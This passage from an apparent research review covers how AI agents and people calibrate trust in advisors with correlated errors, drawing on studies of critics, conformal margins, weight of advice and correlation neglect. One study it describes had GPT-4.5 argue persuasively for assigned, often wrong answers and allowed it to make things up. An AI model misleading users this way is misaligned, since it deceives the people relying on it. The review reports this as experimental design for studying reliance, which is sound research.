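The two small models did slightly worse than the first model when used alone, but combining the scores helped, so they must have caught some errors that the first model's classifier missed. The large models almost replaced that classifier, and with the 72-billion-parameter model, the best setting ignored the classifier. An agent that can consult a model ten times larger might do better to ask that model the question directly. The small models' results are more relevant to an agent whose advisor is already the strongest available. Of the two small models, the one from a different family helped a little more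 as a checker, but one model and one set of questions aren't enough to establish a general rule.

The probe also kept much of its advantage when Tan and colleagues trained the classifiers on one set of questions and tested them on another. Adding the second model raised scores on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

### The advisor's checked record

A record of checked answers turns error correlation to the agent's advantage. Suppose an advisor is right 90% of the time on half the kinds of question and 10% of the time on the other half, and the agent can't tell beforehand which kinds are which. Its expected accuracy on a new kind is 50%. If the agent checks one answer and finds it right, the chance that this is a good kind rises to 90%, and the expected accuracy on the next question of that kind becomes

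0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%

The chance that the advisor answers another question of the same kind correctly would fall to 18% after one wrong answer and rise to 89% after two right ones. Errors on two such questions have a correlation of 0.64 in this example.

The same correlation makes the record a poor guide to other kinds of question. For estimating the advisor's overall accuracy, twenty checked answers of one kind are worth only about 1.5 independent answers. To estimate this accuracy, an agent should therefore check answers to many kinds of question. To decide whether to trust the next answer about a particular library, it should check an answer about that library.

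The response predictor that Shihab and colleagues built has to find the right grouping by itself. The table compares all the predictors, including one that had the true probabilities, on their simulated chain, where the advisor was reliable in only half of the situations. Each predictor had 12 queries, and the results are averages over 60 runs.

| What the predictor used | Average prediction error | Decisions settled correctly |
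|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for every reply | 0.397 | 5.55 |
| Overall frequency of each reply | 0.385 | 5.55 |
| Separate record for each situation | 0.265 | 5.55 |
| Features shared by similar situations | 0.202 | 8.82 |
| True probabilities | 0 | 10.22 |

Keeping separate records reduced the prediction error by a third but did not settle any more decisions, so a more accurate forecast does not necessarily lead to better queries. Using shared features closed 70% of the gap between equal probabilities and the true ones.

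With real Qwen advisors, the learned predictor produced no measurable gain. On the GoToObj task with the smaller advisor, the learner earned an average reward of 0.122 with the learned predictor, 0.110 with overall frequencies and 0.108 with equal probabilities. The advantage over equal probabilities was 0.014 ± 0.019, and results with the larger advisor were similar. The learner requested only about 75 answers in a run, which is little data for learning to predict when a language model errs. A real task may also lack a visible feature like the one that separated reliable situations from unreliable ones in the simulated chain.

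### Predicting an error and predicting a benefit

All these signals mainly predict whether an answer is right, but an agent needs to predict whether advice would improve the outcome. Even a very accurate forecast of failure can be useless for that. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to monitor an agent and predict whether it would fail. When the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the critic either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning. The critic could intervene up to three times in a task of at most 15 steps.

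The critic had a ranking score of 0.94 on unseen tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents solved without the critic and with the best of four versions of it. HotPotQA requires combining facts from several documents, GAIA tests general assistants, and ALFWorld simulates household chores.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 54.7 | 18.9 → 14.5 | 5.8 → 8.6 |
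| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 34.4 → 31.1 | 14.7 → 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 38.5 | 46.7 → 16.7 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

The critic never helped on the first two benchmarks, and it cost MiniMax-M2.1 about 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. Vasudev and colleagues explain this with three rates. Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails alone, *r* the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

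change in success rate = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

and intervention helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, with *r* at about 12% and *d* at about 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. The best version of the critic gained 2.8 points on the full set of 202 tasks. An agent with the same *r* and *d* that failed half its tasks would lose 22 points.

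Pilots like this take little compute, but the estimates can be rough. At an 11% success rate, one pass through 50 tasks gives only five or six successes from which to estimate *d*.

Better prediction would not have solved the problem. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B solved 51% of tasks with the standard critic and 49% with random interventions at the same rate. Intervening only on runs that would otherwise fail, which requires perfect prediction, would have raised the three agents' scores by 4.0 to 7.7 points. Letting an agent finish two runs and picking a successful one whenever there was one would have gained more, 6.7 to 11.0 points, because it never disturbs a run in progress.

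These results come from a company preprint and apply most directly to advice with little content, since the warnings told the agent that it would probably fail but not why. Vasudev and colleagues also tried replacing the generic warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model. Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached alone, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. An advisor with information that the agent lacks might have a much higher *r*.

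A predictor can also get a high ranking score by recognising which issues are hard, without any insight into a particular run. Suppose a coding agent solves 90% of easy issues and 10% of hard ones, and the two are equally common. A predictor that only recognises hard issues gets a ranking score of 0.90. If the agent retries every issue the predictor flags, those retries will succeed 10% of the time. If the agent instead had an independent 50% chance on every attempt at every issue, the same predictor would score 0.5, though retrying after a failure would succeed half the time.

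*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) names three possible causes of failure in coding agents and argues that the cause determines which response can help. Trying again suits a bad run, a persistent error calls for a different model or outside evidence, and the agent should stop if the issue is too hard for any available model. The paper recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions that use the same number of attempts.

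It also recommends reporting ranking scores within each issue as well as pooled over all issues. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) similarly proposes comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. Vasudev and colleagues' score of 0.94 is pooled over 1,372 steps, but these came from runs on only 21 test tasks, and every step in a run had the same label. The critic's errors on those steps were probably correlated, so the score rests on much less evidence than 1,372 independent steps would provide.

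### Setting an error margin from past errors

An agent that forecasts the benefit of advice also needs to know how far off the forecast may be. Shihab and colleagues' controller subtracts a margin from the estimated benefit before comparing it with the price. They set the margin by conformal calibration. The agent collects cases in which it can compare its estimate with a measured benefit, and sorts the errors by size, smallest first. For a margin that should cover 90% of new cases, it adds one to the number of past cases, multiplies by 0.9, rounds up, and takes the error at that position.

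With 99 past cases, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If the next case comes from the same source as the past ones, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions among theirs, so there is at least a 90% chance that it will be within the margin. This holds for any distribution of errors. But if all the past cases concern libraries the advisor knows well, the guarantee doesn't extend to a library that has changed.

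Shihab and colleagues got measured values by copying the state of the simulated world and running it forward with and without the advice. An agent outside a simulation usually can't do this because it sees only one of the two outcomes.

They then audited the margin on cases they had not used to set it. In the first audit, it covered 97% of all cases, but only 59% of those where the estimated value of advice was above zero and the decision to ask was therefore at stake. In a later audit with more cases, it covered 81% of all cases and 47% of those with a positive estimate.

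The average hides the problem because in more than half of the cases, the learner would have taken the advised action anyway, so the estimate had no error. If 80% of cases are trivial in this way and a margin covers all of those but only half of the rest, its overall coverage is 90%, even though it fails in half of the cases where the agent needs it.

Calculating a separate margin for the cases that mattered raised their coverage from 47% to 85%. This was still below the 90% target, and the worst subgroups had coverage between 30% and 43%. The learner's reward didn't change measurably.

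The margin in use was typically 0.002 to 0.003. The margin with the theoretical guarantee was about 2.14, more than any query could gain, so under it the controller never queried the advisor. Nearly all of the larger margin was an allowance for error in estimating the value of advice from a limited number of replies. This allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of independent replies, so cutting it to a hundredth would take 10,000 times as many. If the advisor's replies are correlated, a cluster of them counts as one independent reply, and the agent needs even more replies.

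Even the narrow margin gave little information about the advisor, because it reflected errors in the learner's own estimates. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models received identical margins because advice almost never changed the learner's decision in the calibration cases. Shihab and colleagues propose calibrating instead on cases where the learner asked, the answer changed its action, and the estimated value was close to the price.

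## How people calibrate their trust in automated advisors

People mostly trust an automated advisor according to a general sense of how good it is, although they could record its past errors and calculate a margin from them, as a program can. They base this sense on the mistakes they notice, how the advisor explains itself and how often it agrees with them. Correlated errors can distort all of these cues.

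### Trust and reliance

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for relying on it too little. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation aid misuses it, and an operator who switches off a useful alarm after a few false ones disuses it. People may misuse an advisor with correlated errors by taking its repeated answer as confirmation, then disuse it by abandoning it for every kind of question after one bad experience.

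*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and adds two finer requirements. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust changes when the automation's capability changes. Specificity is whether the trust attaches to a particular function or occasion, or only to the whole system. If an advisor is right on 95% of questions about most programming libraries but 20% of questions about the one-fifth of libraries that have changed, a person who trusts it at 80% on everything is well calibrated on average. But that trust has no specificity and is wrong for every library.

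Trust is a belief about the advisor, while reliance is what the person does with its advice. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching whether people change their answers. The two do not always match. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five questions with a language model. In one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations, and the students learned this each time. In the fifth, 61% of them still switched to its answer. The same group later rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, and the average was 2.5 on a seven-point scale.

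### The weight people give to advice

In a judge-advisor experiment, a person answers a question, sees an advisor's answer and then gives a final answer. When the answers are numbers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer)/(advice − first answer)

The weight a person gives to advice is the fraction of the distance they move from their own estimate to the advisor's. If someone dates an event to 1940, hears 1960 from the advisor and settles on 1946, the weight is 6/20, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) summarize earlier experiments showing that people tend to give advice less weight than their own opinion, especially when they are confident.

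Whether 0.3 is too little depends on how accurate the two estimates are. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the person's errors and *a* that of the advisor's. If neither is biased, the best weight is

(*s*² − ρ*sa*)/(*s*² + *a*² − 2ρ*sa*)

When the person and the advisor are equally accurate, the best weight to put on the advisor's estimate is 0.5 at any error correlation (ρ) below 1. When the person's errors have a standard deviation of 20 years and the advisor's 10, the best weight is 0.8 if ρ is 0 and 1 if ρ is 0.5. Correlated errors are therefore a reason to be less confident after taking a more accurate advisor's advice, but not to move less towards it. Averaging two equally accurate estimates reduces the typical error by 29% if the errors are independent, but by only 13% if ρ is 0.5.

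The weight of advice can't measure how much confidence people gain when advice matches their first answer, because the formula then divides by zero. Experimenters therefore have to drop the cases in which agreement might make people too sure.

The measure can also make a harmful habit look harmless if it is taken from only one answer. Suppose a person first estimates 1940, then moves 30% of the remaining distance toward 1960 each time the advisor gives that answer. After five identical answers, the estimate is 1956.6, a total weight of 0.83 on the advice, although the last four answers added no information. If the two make independent errors and the advisor's are typically half as large, this is close to the best weight of 0.8. If they are equally accurate, the person should have stopped at 1950.

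### Aversion to algorithms and preference for them

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when it forecast better than the human alternative. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

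The two results concern different situations. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the algorithm err and then had to choose between it and a human forecaster. Logg and colleagues' participants generally hadn't seen how the algorithm performed, and they could blend its advice with their own estimate. Someone might well trust an algorithm too much at first and then abandon it too quickly after seeing it err.

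Language models seem to start with the same advantage. Jones and colleagues found that people tended to rely heavily on them in the first conversations and did so less only when they saw evidence of errors. In one of their four experiments, people followed a language model's advice 83% of the time and another person's 65% of the time, and a good record increased reliance on the model more than reliance on the person.

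Losing trust in an advisor after an error is often sensible when its errors are correlated across questions. It is a mistake when the person also starts to distrust the advisor on other kinds of questions, or switches to a source that errs more.

People may also hear advice from a human expert who uses AI. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 157 participants a simulated session in which an adviser helped them plan their university courses. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid choice. Then either the adviser found the error in a rule book without AI help, or an AI assistant caught it, because the adviser had called on it or because it was monitoring the session. Every version ended with a correct schedule.

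Participants who saw an error trusted the adviser less and were less willing to return. They did not trust the AI more for catching it, and who started the check made no measurable difference. One correct intervention is little evidence, so a large rise in trust might not have been justified. The AI was never wrong and each participant saw only one session, so the experiment can't show how trust develops when both sources make mistakes.

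### Counting the same evidence twice

People often treat overlapping reports as if they were independent, which economists call correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* by asking participants to estimate a hidden number. Four computers each produced an independent signal. Participants saw the first signal directly, while three intermediaries each reported the average of the first signal and one of the others.

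Suppose the signals are 100, 60, 40 and 80. The best estimate is their average, 70. The participant sees 100 and three reports of 80, 70 and 90, each the average of 100 and one of the other signals. Averaging these four numbers gives 85, because the first signal gets five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. A participant can recover the other signals by doubling each report and subtracting 100. Some did something similar, but many took the reports at face value.

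Overlap can also raise confidence while lowering accuracy. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009), people estimated the calories in foods, then revised their estimates after seeing other people's. Some saw opinions drawn independently, and others saw opinions selected to produce an artificial consensus. People were more confident after the artificial consensus, but their revised estimates were less accurate.

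An advisor's evidence can overlap with the person's own evidence as well as with the advisor's earlier answers. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), this overlap reduces how much new information the AI adds, and a person who neglects the correlation counts the shared information twice. The model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has separate parameters for the person's awareness of the overlap and the weight they place on the AI.

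Suppose a worker has ten equally useful pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question and is right 80% of the time from these alone. The AI has three pieces. The table applies Kong and colleagues' formula to a worker who ignores any overlap and adds the AI's evidence to her own, at either full weight or 0.285 of full weight.

| The AI's three pieces of evidence | Right at full weight | Right at a weight of 0.285 |
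|---|---|---|
| Already known to the worker | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| New to the worker | 83.1% | 81.7% |

Distrust helps the worker when the AI repeats what she already knows, but makes her less accurate when it doesn't. A more capable AI can also do more harm. If it shared only one of her ten pieces, the worker who gave it full weight would be right 79.2% of the time, slightly more often than if it shared three.

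If the AI shared all ten pieces, her accuracy would return to 80%, because counting everything twice doesn't change which answer the evidence favors. But she would be overconfident, since evidence that should make her 80% sure makes her 94% sure when she counts it twice. In this example, double counting distorts her confidence much more than it reduces her accuracy, so it matters most when she has to decide whether to act, check or abstain.

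Kong and colleagues estimated the figure of 0.285 from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a small Llama model. AI assistance raised their accuracy by 21 points, yet they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone would have been more accurate than people using it. Trusting the AI the optimal amount would have added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the Llama model.

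These data are much better evidence of undertrust than of correlation neglect. The overlap between the people and the models was small, so Kong and colleagues could only weakly estimate how aware people were of it. They also assume that a conversation conveys everything the AI knows, so some of what they count as distrust may reflect information that never reached the person.

### Judging an advisor by how often it agrees

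People who never learn the right answers can still judge an advisor by how often it agrees with them, which is a usable substitute for accuracy as long as their errors and the advisor's are independent. Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Psychology of advisor choice* describes an experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) in which participants received no feedback, and advisors who agreed with them more often had more influence than equally accurate advisors who agreed less often.

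Jaquiery and Yeung then tested whether people would also choose such advisors. In nine online experiments, which analysed data from 360 participants, people first worked with two computer-generated advisors in turn and then picked one for each further question. They either judged which of two boxes contained more dots or answered questions about when historical events took place. In the historical task, some participants learned the right answer after each question. The table shows how often people chose the advisor named first, along with the effect size *d*, which is how many standard deviations the average is from 50%.

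| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% (0.44) | 45% (−0.18) | 67% (0.58) |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% (0.77) | 63% (0.44) | 52% (0.07) |
| Agreeing over accurate | 46% (−0.13) | 51% (0.03) | 17% (−1.37) |

Without feedback, people in both tasks preferred advisors who agreed with them, but only those in the dots task preferred the more accurate advisor. Agreement was weaker evidence of accuracy in the dates task. In the dots task, the more accurate advisor agreed with people on about 63% of questions and the less accurate one on 54%, so someone who counted agreements over 60 questions with each would identify the better advisor about 83% of the time. In the dates task, the rates were 55% and 52% over 15 questions, so the same count would be right only about 58% of the time.

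The second row of the table is the most relevant to correlated errors. In the dots task, the participants and both advisors were each right 71% of the time. The agreeing advisor agreed with 61% of the participants' wrong answers, and the other advisor agreed with 17%. These rates imply that the participants' errors had a correlation of about 0.45 with the agreeing advisor's errors and about −0.17 with the other advisor's. The participants therefore preferred the advisor that shared their mistakes more often.

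By preferring the agreeing advisor, participants lost information. When they and that advisor gave the same answer, it was right 77% of the time, compared with 90% for the other advisor. When either advisor disagreed, it was right only half the time, so neither could help a person who always switched to the advisor's answer or always kept their own. But the less agreeing advisor was a much better guide to when to be sure. In the dates task, where it was also slightly more accurate, it raised participants' accuracy by nine points during the learning phase, compared with four for the agreeing advisor.

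When people chose between an accurate advisor and one that agreed with them, they picked the accurate one 83% of the time with feedback and about half the time without it. Without feedback, some people always chose the accurate advisor and others always chose the agreeing one. The evidence that feedback removes the preference for agreement itself is weaker, because the drop in that preference from 63% to 52% could be due to chance.

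### When an advisor repeats or revises its advice

Most of these experiments use a new question each time. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, had people receive repeated advice on one question. A hidden pot was either blue or red, and 60% of its balls had the pot's colour. In each of 10 or 20 rounds, an advisor drew three balls, put each one back and sent a hint about the pot. A guesser saw only the hint and guessed the colour. The advisor was either honest or wanted the guesser to choose a particular colour, and the guesser knew only how likely each was.

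In theory, a guesser with no other information should always follow the hint. When the advisors were humans who might be biased, guessers followed it about 75% of the time. Kamijo and colleagues estimate that a reversal of the advice cut the odds of following a hint by 57%, and each further repetition of the same advice cut them by 22%. A guesser who would otherwise follow the hint 75% of the time would therefore follow it 56% of the time after a reversal and 70% of the time after one more repetition.

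When guessers knew that the advisor was honest, they were still less willing to follow advice that reversed what it had said before, but they no longer resisted repeated advice. This fits Kamijo and colleagues' explanation that people read consistent advice as a sign of bias and revised advice as a sign of ignorance. Although guessers were less willing to follow reversed advice, after the game they were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to believe that an advisor was honest for each time it had reversed itself.

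Resisting repetition can be reasonable, depending on how honest advisors choose their hints. Suppose half of the advisors are honest and the rest always name their preferred colour. If honest advisors used all the balls they had seen, the first hint would be right 57% of the time, and a growing run of identical hints would raise that towards 66%, so resisting repetition would look like a mistake. But in 89.5% of their decisions, the honest human advisors just reported the majority colour of the latest three balls. Under that rule, an honest advisor rarely gives a long run of identical hints, so a long run suggests bias. The chance that the hint is right rises to 60% after two matching hints, then falls to 51% after ten.

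Kamijo and colleagues point out that following the hint is never worse than guessing. By the tenth repetition, though, a guesser who ignores the hint loses almost nothing. The guessers therefore had better reason to distrust long runs than the comparison with full compliance suggests. An agent should be similarly suspicious of a language model that might be repeating itself.

Other guessers received hints from a computer program whose rules they knew. They followed the hints about six percentage points more often, though this could be due to chance. Kamijo and colleagues write that resistance effectively disappears with a program. That holds when guessers knew the program was unbiased, but when it might be biased, a reversal still cut the odds of following the hint by 53%, while repetition had little effect. Each condition had only 18 to 21 guessers, and people rarely know the rules behind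 a real language model's answers.

### Learning from a language model's record

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn how reliable a language model is from several conversations. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and got about half of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for an assigned answer. For each student, GPT-4.5 was either always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations. The student saw the correct answer after each of these. In the fifth, which covered a question the student felt unsure about, it always disagreed with the student.

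| Record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its last answer |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

If these students had switched at random according to how unsure they were, about 40% would have changed their answer. The advisor's record of four errors out of four clearly mattered, but it didn't cancel the effect of a persuasive conversation. On a two-option question, an advisor that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because a person can choose the opposite answer, but few students seem to have used the advisor this way.

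An advisor's track record helped people decide whether to trust it only when they received feedback. Across the series of experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who received feedback adopted the answers of helpful models 67% of the time and those of unhelpful models 21% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%. Asking an advisor more questions doesn't show how good its advice is unless some of the answers are checked.

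Even with feedback, the students learned how reliable the advisor was overall, but not which of its answers to trust. In the last conversation, half of the model's answers were right, regardless of its earlier record. Students adopted 82% of its false answers and 76% of its true ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In the group whose model had always been right before, they adopted 96% of the false ones. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had some resolution but little specificity. This would leave them vulnerable to an advisor with a good average record and a block of persistent errors.

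The conversations also made the students much more confident. On the last question, average confidence rose from 21 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. If 0 means a coin toss and 100 means certainty, as the researchers' baseline assumes, the students went from about 60% to 88% sure of being right. Half of the advice was wrong, so accuracy could hardly have improved, and their confidence should have stayed roughly where it was.

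In the study, people consulted the model repeatedly on different questions, so the results are relevant to errors that are correlated across questions. They don't show how people respond to the same answer given twice. The model's answers were also meant to persuade, and it was allowed to make things up, so an ordinary assistant that is simply mistaken may be less convincing.

### Explanations, warnings and sources

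A person who can't check an answer may judge its reliability by how the advisor presents it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident without making the answers more accurate. Rewording the explanations to express the model's own confidence brought people's estimates closer to its true accuracy.

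A model is often no less confident when it makes a persistent error than when it is right, so an honest statement of its confidence could make a person more certain of the mistake.

Measuring reliance on right and wrong answers separately shows whether an intervention improves people's judgement or only changes how much advice they accept. Suppose a person answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an advisor answers 80% correctly, with independent errors. When they disagree, the advisor is right 73% of the time. A warning that lowers the person's acceptance of both right and wrong advice by 20 percentage points would reduce their accuracy on those questions by about nine points. It would improve accuracy only if it lowered acceptance of wrong advice by at least 2.7 times as much as acceptance of right advice.

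*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations led people to rely more on right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources are the more promising remedy for persistent errors because they let people check an answer against something other than the advisor's word, whereas a model that has learned an outdated fact may explain it without contradicting itself. The paper's two experiments tested reactions to single answers, so they don't show whether people learn to use these signals over time.

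### Seeing the same question answered several times

Someone who asks several advisors, or one advisor several times, has to interpret the pattern of answers. If 20 independent advisors are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right. Even so, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that at least two advisors will be on each side in 61% of cases. A person who takes any split as a sign of failure would therefore often distrust a reliable panel.

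A narrow split justifies some doubt. With 14 advisors who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. In the correlated panels that Sasahara and colleagues simulated, splits were rarer, so a user would see fewer warnings even though agreement was weaker evidence of a correct answer. They had no data on how people respond to splits and proposed testing this.

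In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people either one answer from GPT-4 or ten answers to the same prompt, and told them to imagine having asked the question on ten separate occasions. Seeing ten answers made no statistically significant difference to their trust ratings. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect.

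In the interviews, several people who had asked a model who invented the light bulb took consistency among its answers as a sign of accuracy. One said that ten outputs gave "a little bit more confirmation". Another person saw the differences between answers as evidence that the model knew a lot. Neither interpretation accounts for whether the model would repeat the same mistake across answers.

Another question was a logic puzzle, for which the paper reproduces ten of the model's answers. Keira is the oldest child in her family and Clarissa the youngest in hers. Both have brothers, so Clarissa is the one with an elder brother. Eight of the ten answers began by naming Keira. Someone who counted only those opening statements would have been confident in the wrong answer, but two of the eight later contradicted themselves and named Clarissa, which gave a careful reader a reason to work through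 the puzzle. A fully persistent advisor would have given no such hint. Researchers could test whether people can tell the difference by showing them matching answers from both kinds of advisor, letting them learn how often each repeats its mistakes, and measuring how much the repeated answers raise their confidence.
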